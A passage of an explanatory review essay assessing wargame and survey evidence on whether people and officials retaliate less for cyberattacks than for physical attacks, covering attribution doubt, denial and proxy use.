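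Jensen and the political scientist Brandon Valeriano go further in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019) and argue that cyber operations can serve as an off-ramp, an option that lets a government respond to a crisis without moving towards war. A leader who can only protest diplomatically or send warships may send the warships. With a cyber option, the leader can harm the rival and show resolve without moving any forces.

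To test this, they surveyed about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised a fictional country, Green, in its dispute with Purple. Both were nuclear powers with a history of recent crises. The survey had four versions, which varied by whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether Green had cyber options for responding.

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, picked by about 10% of Americans, 16% of Russians and 6% of Israelis. The share of Americans who wanted to escalate varied little across the four versions of the story, from 8% to 11%. This is decent evidence that a cyber incident doesn't inflame a crisis by itself. It doesn't show that people forgive cyberattacks more readily than bombings, because no version included a bombing that did the same damage.

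The best evidence that cyber options offer an off-ramp comes from the kinds of response people chose. Among the proportional responses, Americans picked a show of military force 110 times when they had no cyber options and 66 times when they did. But the cyber versions offered more responses to choose from, so part of the drop may have occurred even if people had chosen at random.

Many of the cyber choices weren't attacks. In all three countries, the most popular proportional cyber option was to improve one's own defences. Americans chose that 130 times and chose to deface a website only 21 times. Having a harmless option may well calm a crisis, but that doesn't show that a government can safely relieve pressure to retaliate by hacking its rival.

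The Atlantic Council paper also reports that Russians de-escalated more than expected when they had cyber options. The expected figure was based on responses from all three countries, and Russians were more inclined than average to de-escalate even without cyber options. Among Russians alone, about 53% chose to de-escalate with cyber options and 49% without them. With 500 people in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance.

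The off-ramp theory is also hard to reconcile with the games that officials played. Leaders can use a cyber operation to avoid sending bombers only if they use it first, but in five of Schneider's six games it came after the conventional strikes. Jensen and Banks likewise found that players tended to try military, economic or diplomatic alternatives before offensive cyber operations. Surveys with mild cyber options may be a poor guide to how officials would treat a serious attack on another country's infrastructure.

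### Threats in Tantalus

If players don't care much about cyberattacks, we might expect them to make little effort to prevent them. Researchers can observe how much effort players make in *Tantalus*, an online game from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre.

Three players each lead an imaginary country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. They can invest in their own economy, spy, or attack a rival by kinetic, cyber or nuclear means. According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024), the number of rounds is random, between 12 and 18. That presumably stops players from saving their attacks for a final round in which nobody can retaliate. A player needs three victory points to win, and several players or none can win.

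Each round has four phases:

1. Planning: each player chooses an action, such as a cyberattack on a rival's factories.
2. Threats: players can warn one another of the punishment for particular actions.
3. Revision: a player whose planned action falls under a threat can change it.
4. Execution: the game carries out the final choices.

The third phase of *Tantalus* is its innovation. In real life, when a country threatens a rival and the rival does nothing, nobody outside the rival's government knows whether the threat worked or the rival never planned to attack. In the game, researchers know what the player intended before the threat arrived, so they can count a success for deterrence if the player planned an attack and then dropped it.

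*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional attack, but players issued them far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack. Booth and Reddie think players had resigned themselves to being hacked, and that governments that do the same are neglecting an effective tool. They also found that threatening a cyberattack was less effective than threatening a nuclear attack.

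The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much less "far less often" means or how close to equal "about as likely" is. A bigger problem is that players chose when to make threats. They may have threatened would-be hackers only when they expected the threat to work, in which case additional threats would be less successful than the ones they made. The researchers would have to assign threats at random to find out whether this is true.

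The rules could also explain why players made fewer threats against cyberattacks. *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space* (Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the game in which threats use up resources. If a player takes an action that another player made a threat to deter, the one who made the threat gains an advantage in a counter-attack. But players learn who was responsible for some attacks only several rounds later, to imitate the difficulty of tracing hackers. If the final version kept these rules, threats against hacking were less useful, because the player making the threat might not learn in time whom to punish. Players who saved their resources for other threats may have been acting sensibly rather than giving up.

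Unlike the other games, *Tantalus* measures how people try to prevent attacks and whether they back down when threatened. The published results don't compare how forcefully players retaliated after cyberattacks and after kinetic ones. The lack of threats is consistent with people taking hacking less seriously, but it doesn't show whether they would also respond more mildly once an attack had done serious damage.

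### Can we trust the players?

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that includes the creators of *Tantalus*, describes a three-way trade-off in designing these games. Researchers want a game to be realistic, hold players' attention and isolate the cause they are studying, but improving one of these often worsens another. A realistic crisis has so many details that researchers can't tell which one mattered. A very simple game gives clean data, but players may get bored and choose carelessly.

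Schneider's six games are among the more realistic wargames. They differed so much from one another that the pattern of restraint is unlikely to be the result of one scenario, but with so many differences, nobody can say what caused it. Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, recommend using traditional games like these to generate ideas, then testing them in experimental games.

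Experimental games often keep conditions constant by leaving out an opponent who can react. More than 250 people played the briefing-packet version of Jensen and Valeriano's crisis against an enemy that couldn't react. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) used the International Crisis Wargame, with 580 players, to study cyber threats to nuclear forces. The enemy in that game couldn't react either, and Reddie and colleagues point out that nothing players do in its first round changes the second. This seriously limits research on escalation, which usually involves two sides reacting to each other. One-sided games can show how a team responds to an attack, but not whether the enemy would accept that response or answer it with something worse.

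*Island Intercept* and *Tantalus* do have live opponents, but they have other weaknesses. In *Island Intercept*, players who know they are playing China may act out a stereotype of it. Reddie and colleagues saw something similar in *SIGNAL*, their earlier game about nuclear weapons. Its countries were imaginary, but players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe.

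The designers also decide how much harm a cyberattack does. In the early version of *Tantalus*, they made the effects of cyberattacks vary much more than those of other attacks, because they believed real cyberattacks behave this way. In *Island Intercept*, cards tell players how likely each cyber operation is to succeed. If players treat cyber weapons as unreliable or not very threatening, they may only be responding sensibly to numbers the designers chose. The CSIS exercises avoided weak cyberattacks by inventing extremely deadly ones, but nobody knows how realistic those are.

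Wargame players face no real losses, and people often take this as a reason to think they are too aggressive, since nobody dies if they start a war. If so, the restraint in Schneider's games is even more striking. But players could also be too restrained, because they only read about an attack and haven't lost anyone or seen the bodies on television. If anger drives retaliation for bombings, a game will leave much of it out, and the real gap between responses to a bomb and to a hack could be wider than in any game.

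Defenders of wargames, such as Booth and Reddie, reply that to some extent "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all." Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. Governments also keep many of their most sophisticated operations secret, so public records probably overrepresent crude attacks made with readily available tools. Computer simulations can generate unlimited data, but their designers have to build in assumptions about how people behave.

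The scarcity is a good reason to run the games, but it doesn't make their results more accurate. The finding that officials are reluctant to use cyber weapons early is fairly solid, since it recurred with different adversaries and different players. The finding that they don't retaliate is weaker, because players retaliated in 2019 and again in the Iran exercise. None of these games gave one group of players a bombing and another a cyberattack with the same damage, number of deaths and certainty about the attacker, so we can't tell how much of the restraint was due to the weapon itself.

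## Does the public want less retaliation when the weapon is a cyberattack?

Survey experiments can compare a cyberattack with a bombing that kills just as many people, which the wargames did not do. The results suggest that the public often wants less force after a cyberattack, but findings conflict on whether this holds when people have died.

Elected leaders deciding how to retaliate may worry about doing more or less than voters will accept. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, say scholars have slowly come to agree that public opinion has at least a measurable effect on decisions about sustained military operations. Marks (2019), in the Washington Post newsletter *The Cybersecurity 202*, reported research suggesting that the American public may press leaders for restraint, to keep a cyber conflict from escalating out of control.

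Public opinion may also affect whether rivals believe a threat. During Donald Trump's first term, rumours circulated in Washington that the administration would threaten nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack on American infrastructure. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Jacquelyn Schneider argued in Good Authority, a political science publication, that only widespread public support would make such a threat credible. Their claim is probably too strong, since a president can order a nuclear strike without public support. But a rival that knew most Americans thought the response excessive would have some reason to doubt the threat.

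### Thousands dead, from code or from bombs

To measure that support, Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read about an attack on critical infrastructure in the United States. The attacker used a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear weapon, and the harm varied from one version to another, with financial losses in some and mass casualties in others. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliating with airstrikes was:

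- 42% after a cyberattack
- 55% after a conventional attack
- 62% after a nuclear attack

If the effects-based view were right, the three figures would be about equal. The 13-point gap between the cyberattack and the conventional attack favours the means-based view, but it is not very large. Two-fifths of these respondents were still willing to answer hacking with bombing.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. With three weapons and at least two levels of harm, each version had fewer than 200 readers on average, so the true gap could be only a few points or more than 20.

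A more basic problem is that respondents may fill in details that the description leaves out. Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the gap. Respondents may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, because they have never seen one. They may also find it less frightening, because it involves no bombs and deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later. Or they may assume that the government would be less sure who was responsible. If so, part of the gap reflects doubt about who attacked rather than the type of weapon. Hedgecock and Sukin argue in *Responding to uncertainty* that such doubt matters more than the weapon or the damage.

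### How much do deaths matter?

Shandler and colleagues build on an experiment by Kreps and Das, published in 2017, which found that deaths greatly affect public support for retaliation. Its 2,000 American respondents read about a cyberattack that intelligence officials blamed on Russia. In one scenario the hackers drained billions of dollars from bank accounts, and in the other they caused meltdowns at nuclear power plants that killed hundreds or thousands of people.

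Support for airstrikes was about 32 percentage points higher in the lethal scenario, while support for sanctions or a similar cyberattack on Russia hardly changed. Within each scenario, more deaths or larger dollar losses raised support for airstrikes by only about 4 points, which fell just short of statistical significance.

The two scenarios differed in more than deaths, though. A meltdown also contaminates land and destroys a reactor, and many people particularly dread radiation, so some of the 32 points may come from these other features. Even so, the harm the hackers caused made a large difference to the response, although the weapon was the same throughout.

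In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) separated the effects of an attack's features more thoroughly with a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical attacks while researchers randomly vary several details at once. Americans generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers.

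According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, which summarises Leal and Musgrave's study, respondents thought billions of dollars in losses deserved about the same retaliation as several deaths. An attack that causes no visible destruction may therefore provoke a serious response if the damage is large enough. Support for harsher options rose gradually with the severity of the attack, and Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe attacks and milder ones.

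Neither experiment included a bombing, so neither can show that the public's leniency towards cyberattacks shrinks when people die. Deaths might raise support for airstrikes by 32 points after both cyberattacks and bombings, which would leave the gap in support unchanged. To find out, researchers have to vary both the weapon and the number of deaths.

### The train experiment

Shandler and colleagues did this with fake television news. In October 2018 they recruited 607 people in the United States, 597 in the United Kingdom and 644 in Israel. (An earlier pilot brought the total to 2,028.) Most respondents watched a professionally made report of a terrorist attack on a railway, with the branding of a well-known broadcaster in their country. There were four versions:

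| | Cyberattack | Conventional attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethal | A train derails, killing seven people and critically injuring ten | The same |
| Non-lethal | Thieves take tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards | The same |

A fifth group saw no report. Everyone then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on military and civilian targets on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers combined these ratings into a single retaliation score.

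Respondents wanted less retaliation for the cyberattack than for the conventional attack when the victims only lost money, but just as much when people died. This is the most direct evidence that the public's leniency towards cyberattacks disappears once someone is killed.

The differences were fairly small. The non-lethal cyberattack drew the least support for retaliation, about 0.4 points below the lethal conventional attack. That gap is about the same as the difference made by one or two steps on a seven-point scale of political views, where each step to the right raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

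The lethal result is hard to reconcile with the 13-point gap that Kreps and Schneider found even with thousands dead. This may be because the retaliation score combines missile strikes with hacking. If respondents wanted missile strikes after a conventional attack and cyber strikes after a cyberattack, the two groups could have had the same score. Kreps and Schneider's figures are for airstrikes alone, so they would show that difference.

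Shandler and colleagues conclude that there is a "lethality threshold", but they tested only two outcomes, seven deaths and none, which isn't enough to distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise in support for retaliation. Leal and Musgrave tested more levels of damage and found a gradual rise, which makes a threshold less likely.

The attacks in the news reports were also acts of terrorism, and in the reports of cyberattacks, nobody had yet identified the culprit. People might respond differently to an attack by a known government, especially one with nuclear weapons.

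### Differences between countries

The differences in responses in the train experiment came mainly from Israel and the United Kingdom. Americans wanted about the same amount of retaliation whichever report they watched. Only about 120 Americans watched each version, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of the weapon. Still, the evidence for a lethality threshold is weakest in the country where researchers have done most of the other surveys.

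Shandler and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Israelis live with ongoing conflicts, so they may find it easier to imagine who attacked them and how their country could strike back. Attitudes to revenge also vary between countries, and an earlier study found much less support for revenge in the United Kingdom than in the United States.

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Whitt and colleagues surveyed 1,336 Americans and 2,000 Russians in 2021, and told some of them that their government had suffered a foreign cyberattack. People in both countries preferred de-escalation, though the Americans were readier to escalate. This is some evidence that restraint is not peculiar to the United States. It doesn't tell us whether Russians are more lenient towards hacks than towards bombs, because the study compared a cyberattack only with no attack.

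### Is anger the reason?

Schneider suspects that people respond mildly to hacks because virtual damage doesn't make them angry. The train experiment is a partial test of this idea, because Shandler and colleagues measured participants' anger, anxiety and sense of threat. All four news reports made viewers angrier and more anxious than people who saw no report. Angrier people wanted more retaliation, but anxiety and a sense of threat did not explain support for it.

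The researchers then estimated how much each type of attack raised support for retaliation by making people angry. The increase was 0.10 points for cyberattacks and 0.11 for conventional attacks. Anger may well drive support for retaliation, but these estimates provide no evidence that it does so less after cyberattacks. They combined lethal and non-lethal attacks, however, so the response to the theft of money could still have been weaker.

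There are also reasons to doubt that anger was the cause. The researchers measured anger but didn't assign it at random, and people who favour retaliation may be quicker to anger. People who saw no report wanted as much retaliation as those who saw a report of a deadly attack, even though they were less angry. Shandler and colleagues suspected that this group had imagined a terrible attack, and a follow-up survey of 737 people supported that explanation. That makes the group a poor baseline for measuring how much the reports raised support for retaliation.

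### Damage that nobody can film

The experiments differ in how well they represent the typical hack, which leaves no bodies or wreckage:

| Study | Cyberattack compared with a kinetic one? | Lethal damage | Non-lethal damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kreps and Schneider | Yes | Thousands dead | Financial losses |
| Kreps and Das | No | Hundreds or thousands dead | Billions stolen from banks |
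| Leal and Musgrave | No | Several levels | Several levels of economic loss |
| Shandler and colleagues | Yes | Seven dead | Millions stolen from credit cards |
| Whitt and colleagues | No | Not varied | Not varied |

None of the existing studies varies visibility by itself. The deadly attacks in them would also produce the most dramatic pictures, so we can't tell whether people respond to the deaths or to being able to picture the destruction. Researchers could separate the two by telling all participants about the same deadly cyberattack and showing only half of them footage of the wreckage.

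A poll about a real hack gives some idea of how people respond to an attack that causes no visible destruction. In December 2020, Americans learned that Russian operatives had spent months stealing information from the Pentagon, the Treasury and large companies, partly through software from the firm SolarWinds. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 Americans taken soon afterwards. Asked which response they most preferred, 42% chose a cyber or physical attack, 42% sanctions, 9% a public denunciation and 6% no response.

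The poll also asked about a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack", sponsored by Russia, that stole large amounts of personal data. More than two-thirds of respondents preferred to strike back, about 25 points more than for SolarWinds. That gap is almost twice as large as the one Kreps and Schneider found for deadly attacks, which fits the idea that people are most lenient towards cyberattacks when nobody dies.

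But the two cases differ in more than the weapon, since SolarWinds was real and the physical attack was hypothetical. Many people regard hacks like SolarWinds as ordinary spying, while "physical attack" suggests violence even if the aim is only to steal data. The published percentages are also inconsistent. In the breakdown by sex, 59% of men and 40% of women chose a cyber or physical attack, so the overall figure could be 42% only if about nine in ten respondents were women.

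A separate January 2021 poll, reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *SolarWinds Hack*, supports these findings. At least seven in ten people across political affiliations favoured more sanctions on Russia. Nearly half of Democrats and Republicans also favoured hacking the Russian government's computers, but no more than a quarter wanted to hack civilian infrastructure. Many people therefore wanted to hack back even though the SolarWinds hack had caused no visible damage.

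People may also be lenient because they haven't noticed the attack. Only 48% of respondents in the National Interest poll had seen some or a lot of news about SolarWinds. Of these, 39% favoured a cyber reply, compared with 27% of the rest. People who follow the news may already be more hawkish, so coverage didn't necessarily cause the difference. But news of a bombing in an American city would reach almost everyone within hours, whereas a government can keep a hack quiet and face no public pressure.

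### Do survey answers predict decisions?

People who answer a survey don't have to live with the consequences. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested how far a survey result holds up when people have to act, by studying the same question with a survey and with *SIGNAL*, the online game about nuclear weapons. The question was whether countries become more likely to use nuclear weapons if they own "tailored" ones, which have a small explosive yield or disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The study didn't compare responses to cyberattacks and bombs.

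In the survey, 208 people advised an imaginary leader through a crisis that included a rival's new military base, an anonymous cyberattack and a nuclear threat. Some had only large nuclear weapons, while others also had tailored ones. In the game, three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, competed for territory and resources. The percentages below follow from Reddie and Goldblum's published estimates.

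| | Large weapons only | Large and tailored weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who recommended nuclear use in the survey | 33% | 64% |
| Games in which a player used nuclear weapons | 73% | 73% |

The tailored weapons made a large difference in the survey but almost none in the 425 games. A rush of attacks in the last round could have hidden an effect, but when Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, the figures were about 61% and 66%, still not a statistically significant difference.

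Part of the explanation may be that survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked. Far fewer made nuclear weapons their first choice. About 9% of those offered only large weapons did so, compared with 15% of those also offered tailored ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *SIGNAL* players had to use a token to prepare each attack, and their opponents could retaliate. People may approve of an option on a list but be unwilling to choose it when they have to give something up or risk retaliation.

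This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people rate each form of retaliation separately, as they did in the train experiment. Someone who gives missile strikes a high rating may like sanctions even more. Respondents to the National Interest poll had to choose a single preferred response, and support for striking back was still much lower after the hack than after the physical attack. The leniency towards cyberattacks is therefore unlikely to come entirely from people approving of every option on a list. However, the poll's respondents faced no consequences for choosing force.

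The game may not be a better guide to what governments would do. Players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of games, while no government has used one in war since 1945. When use is already so common, a new kind of weapon can't increase it by as much. The comparison shows that the size of an effect can depend heavily on how researchers measure it, but it doesn't show which method comes closer to a real crisis.

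Survey respondents are also members of the public, not the leaders who would decide whether to retaliate. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had a college degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or a job in national security. This is weak evidence that leaders would respond similarly, since working in national security is very different from being responsible for a war. In Schneider's wargames, experts and senior leaders declined to retaliate even for catastrophic cyberattacks on allies, while 42% of the public in her survey with Kreps supported airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans. The victims were different, so this doesn't prove that the public is more aggressive, but leaders who want to show restraint after a deadly cyberattack might face considerable public pressure to retaliate.

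Leaders can also change what the public wants. In the experiment by Kreps and Das, support for sanctions, a cyber reply and airstrikes each rose by about 6 points when respondents heard that both parties agreed on who was responsible. There was no such agreement after the SolarWinds hack. Trump said the media had exaggerated it, while Joe Biden, then president-elect, promised to impose "substantial costs" on the culprits. Shandler and colleagues suggest that a government could increase support for retaliation by stirring up anger, or reduce it by calming people down. A survey taken before a crisis can't measure that influence, because its respondents haven't yet heard their leaders argue for or against retaliation.

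## Does doubt or denial about the attacker restrain retaliation?

Americans are less willing to retaliate when they doubt who attacked them, whether the attack was a cyberattack or a bombing. An attacker's denial can also lower support for retaliation, but strong evidence of guilt removes most of that effect. When people know who attacked, the use of hackers or proxies seems to change what kind of retaliation they want more than whether they want any.

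### Certainty and speed

Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to answer a cyberattack with airstrikes, but they couldn't rule out that respondents had assumed the government was less sure of the culprit. Hedgecock and Sukin addressed this problem in *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) with a survey experiment that varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the government was about the attacker and how soon it reached that conclusion.

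In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin found that support for retaliation was lower when attribution was slow or uncertain, which they call "covertness". Covertness affected support more than the weapon or the damage did, and it also lowered support after physical attacks. Some of the public's leniency towards hacking may therefore be leniency towards any attack of unclear origin. This fits the decision rule described earlier, although the weapon could still have a smaller effect of its own.

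The surprising result concerns damage. Respondents strongly supported retaliation however large the attack was, so Hedgecock and Sukin found no evidence for the effects-based view. Yet deaths made a large difference in the experiment by Kreps and Das and some difference in the train experiment. The designs could explain the conflict in several ways:

- If most people already want to retaliate for the smallest attack, a larger one can't raise support by much. High support at every level of damage is what we would expect to see in that case.
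- Deaths may change which response people want without changing whether they want one. In the experiment by Kreps and Das, the lethal scenario mainly raised support for airstrikes, a shift that a general question about retaliation could miss.
- The range of damage matters too. An experiment that compares bad attacks with worse ones may find little, as Kreps and Das did within each of their scenarios, even if the step from no deaths to some deaths is important.
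- Respondents who read that the government isn't sure who attacked have a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on the damage. Kreps and Das told everyone that intelligence officials blamed Russia.

The finding about certainty is therefore more convincing than the finding about damage. One experiment that detected no effect of damage shouldn't outweigh several that did, especially when support for retaliation may already have been too high to rise much further.

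### How sure is sure enough?

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) surveyed 2,025 Americans for *Cyberattacks and public opinion* to find out how much certainty about the attacker the public demands. They used a discrete-choice experiment, in which people compare whole scenarios and pick the one they prefer. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* gives a typical question. In one scenario, intelligence sources are 70% certain that China carried out a cyberattack on the United States. In the other, they are 40% certain that it was the United Kingdom. The scenarios also gave the proposed means of retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. Respondents chose whether to retaliate and against whom.

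Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. The researchers estimate that authorities need to be about 60% certain to win public support for an economic, diplomatic or military response. But the threshold depends on the suspect. At 50% certainty, respondents were more inclined to retaliate against China than against the United Kingdom. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

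There are two possible reasons respondents treated China more harshly. They may think it less bad to punish a rival by mistake, and so accept weaker evidence. Or they may add their own suspicions to the intelligence estimate, so that "50% certain" feels more like 70% when the suspect is China. If the second explanation is right, a government can't restrain the public just by announcing that the evidence is weak.

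The 60% figure is also an average over the scenarios the researchers wrote, not a fixed rule that voters apply, and it concerns only cyberattacks. Physical attacks might have the same threshold, in which case governments would respond more mildly to hacks only because hacks meet it less often.

In real incidents, people may not know whether there was an attack. Georgia Tech describes an alarming report of a major cyberattack on a Florida water plant, where an employee had actually made a mistake. Ryan Shandler, one of the three researchers, says that people react strongly to incidents like this even when they don't know who was responsible. People who are afraid but have no suspect may be more likely to support surveillance, but they have nobody to retaliate against.

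### Angry victims need less proof

Weak evidence restrains people only if they notice that it is weak. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) argue in *Can you have it both ways?* that anger explains why the victims of an unclaimed attack often feel sure who did it while outsiders with the same information remain doubtful. Angry people want someone to blame, rely more on mental shortcuts and prejudices, and feel more certain than the evidence warrants. Outsiders are less angry, so they are more likely to give the suspect the benefit of the doubt.

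An experiment tested this explanation with 402 people who read about a terrorist attack, and the results were consistent with it. The experiment didn't involve hacking, but it suggests that an attacker could fool a country's allies even if it fails to fool the country itself, and the allies would then be reluctant to support retaliation.

Visible damage may itself make people more certain about who attacked them. Pischedda and colleagues cite research on mock juries in which gruesome photographs made jurors angrier, more likely to convict and more confident that the prosecution had enough evidence. If voters behave like jurors, footage of a bombed street would make them surer who bombed it, even though the footage doesn't show who did it. After an attack that nobody can film, the victims would be less angry and would also examine the evidence more carefully, both of which would help the attacker.

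Nobody has tested that chain of effects for a hack. One reason to doubt it is that, in the train experiment, cyberattacks raised support for retaliation through anger about as much as conventional attacks did. But viewers in both cases saw a dramatic news report, so the experiment couldn't show how angry people would be without one.

### Denying the obvious

Some governments deny responsibility for attacks that observers know they carried out. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, call these attacks "nominally covert" and ask whether such denials achieve anything. They ran three experiments with samples of the American public, none of which involved a cyberattack.

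Respondents read a fictional news report in which naval vessels attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. Half read that the attacking government claimed responsibility, and the other half that it denied involvement. Everyone rated four possible responses: public condemnation, economic sanctions, airstrikes, and a declaration of war with an invasion. Bloch and McManus combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more support for escalation. The effects below come from the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*.

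| Attacker | Evidence | Respondents | Effect of denial on the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian | 954 | −13.7 |
| Qatar | Independent observers said the ships looked Qatari | 477 | −20.4 |
| Iran | Eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and investigative journalism | 492 | −3.0 |

A drop of almost 14 points is substantial. In the first experiment with Iran, denial reduced support for airstrikes by 22% and support for war by 19%, relative to their original levels. Denial worked even better for Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States. Similarly, the public was more willing to doubt the guilt of the United Kingdom than that of China.

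With strong evidence against Iran, most of the effect of denial disappeared. The remaining 3 points could be due to chance, and denial clearly reduced support only for condemnation and sanctions, not for airstrikes or war. With weaker evidence, the average score in the appendix was about 62 after a claim of responsibility and 48 after a denial. With stronger evidence, the averages were about 68 and 64, so the extra evidence mostly affected people who had read the denial. This comparison is rough because the two samples answered ten months apart.

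Bloch and McManus tested three explanations for why a denial might restrain retaliation. People may become less sure who was responsible, or they may feel less insulted. They may also worry less about their country's reputation, because only an open attack looks like a dare. Bloch and McManus compare this to a professor who bans outside reading in class. The professor can pretend not to notice a student looking at a phone, but would lose authority by ignoring one who holds up a newspaper.

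Uncertainty seemed to matter most. Bloch and McManus estimate that it accounted for 32% of the effect in the first experiment, against 22% for reputation and 10% for insult. For Qatar, uncertainty accounted for 60%. These shares depend on the method. When the researchers allowed the three feelings to influence one another, the shares in the first experiment fell to 21%, 18% and 6% respectively.

The order of the questions is another problem. Respondents said how they wanted to retaliate before they answered the questions about guilt, reputation and insult, so someone who had just rejected airstrikes could justify that choice by expressing doubt about Iran's guilt. The researchers assigned the denial at random, so it did reduce support for escalation, but why it did so is much less certain.

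We also can't tell from this design whether a denial calms people or a claim of responsibility angers them, because every respondent read one or the other. If the difference comes only from anger at the claim, an attacker could get the same benefit by saying nothing. Bloch and McManus expect silence to help less than a full denial, but they didn't test it. This gap is important for hacking because many hackers never comment on their attacks.

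### A denial that made no difference

Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found that whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility for an explosion made no significant difference to American respondents' support for an airstrike or war against Russia. Respondents read that the explosion happened at a NATO base in Poland that was supplying weapons to Ukraine, and that intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was probably responsible but couldn't rule out an accident.

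Russia's military strength may explain this. Many Americans would oppose an airstrike on a nuclear power even if it didn't deny the attack, so a denial can't reduce support much further. Bloch and McManus expect denials to have less effect when the attacker is stronger, because people are then already afraid to escalate. Iran and Qatar are both much weaker than the United States, so a denial could reduce support more in their scenarios.

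The results are also partly compatible. Pischedda and Cheon asked about airstrikes and war. Bloch and McManus found no clear effect on those two responses either when the evidence against Iran was strong. Denials probably help an attacker most when the evidence is modest, the victim has no particular reason to distrust the attacker, and retaliation would be fairly safe.

Hacks often meet the condition about evidence. Bloch and McManus point out that proof of responsibility for a cyberattack is hard for ordinary people to understand, so they have to trust experts, and many don't. They add that AI can create persuasive fake evidence, which may make people doubt real evidence too. A denied hack could therefore plausibly draw a milder response than a denied attack on a tanker, but their experiments don't measure this.

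### What the cadets chose

In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment at the US Military Academy, West Point, 735 cadets read about an attack by the Iranian army, by insurgents sponsored by Iran or by insurgents with no named sponsor. These descriptions removed much of the doubt about who the attacker was. The casualties were the same whichever weapon the attackers used.

Nobody in the story denied anything, because Sukin and Hedgecock treat the use of code or a proxy as deniable in itself. The main results for the two weapons bear on their prediction of more frequent but less intense escalation:

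| Cadets' preferred response | After a cyberattack | After an armed attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as escalation | 40.7% | 5.0% |
| Counted as de-escalation | 26.1% | 43.0% |
| Cyber operation | About 44% | 12% |
| Kinetic operation | About 33% | About 60% |

The 44% and 60% are approximate because they combine several published results. The top and bottom rows seem to conflict. Cadets escalated eight times as often after a cyberattack, but were only about half as likely to choose physical force.

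Overall support for a military response, whether cyber or kinetic, was 5.7 points higher after a cyberattack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These cadets were therefore no less likely to retaliate for a cyberattack, but they often retaliated with one of their own. After a cyberattack, they were 7.7 points less likely to choose the most forceful option, a kinetic strike on a state.

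This pattern is consistent with a firebreak, but only a partial one, because a third of the cadets responded to a cyberattack with physical force. Few cadets used cyber operations to de-escalate, with only 12% choosing one after an armed attack.

Attacking through proxies protected Iran from retaliation better than attacking with code did. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% of cadets wanted a kinetic strike on Iran. When insurgents sponsored by Iran carried it out, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran. When the story named no sponsor, 58% of cadets guessed that there was one, most often Iran or China. Even so, 72% wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and only 8% against the state they suspected.

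In their written explanations, many cadets said they wanted to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. One who favoured hitting the insurgents described it as "getting the point across in the safest manner". Another preferred a cyber reply because "a physical attack might escalate the conflict too much". A few worried about proof, including one who noted that the United States couldn't necessarily prove Iran's role and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran. But such concerns were rare, which suggests that the cadets spared Iran mainly because they feared a wider war.

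### When does a reply count as escalation?

The difference between 40.7% and 5.0% depends on how Sukin and Hedgecock labelled the replies. Their rule compares each reply with the original attack in two respects, the weapon and the target:

1. If the reply uses the same kind of weapon against the same kind of actor, it is proportional. A cyberattack on insurgents in response to a cyberattack by insurgents is an example.
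2. If the reply moves from code to physical force, or from a proxy to its state sponsor, it is escalation. One such move is enough, even if the reply is milder in the other respect.
3. If the reply moves only in the opposite direction, it is de-escalation. Sanctions, denunciation and doing nothing also belong here.

No reply to an armed attack by the Iranian army can count as escalation, because the attack already involved both the more serious weapon and the more serious actor.

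The next table compares the cadets' choices with random ones. Sukin and Hedgecock published the figures for the insurgents, and those for the army follow from their rule and averages.

| Attack | Replies that count as escalation | Expected from random choice | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack by the Iranian army | Any kinetic operation | 29% | About 27% |
| Cyberattack by insurgents sponsored by Iran | Any kinetic operation, or a cyber operation against Iran | 43% | 54% |
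| Armed attack by the Iranian army | None | 0% | 0% |
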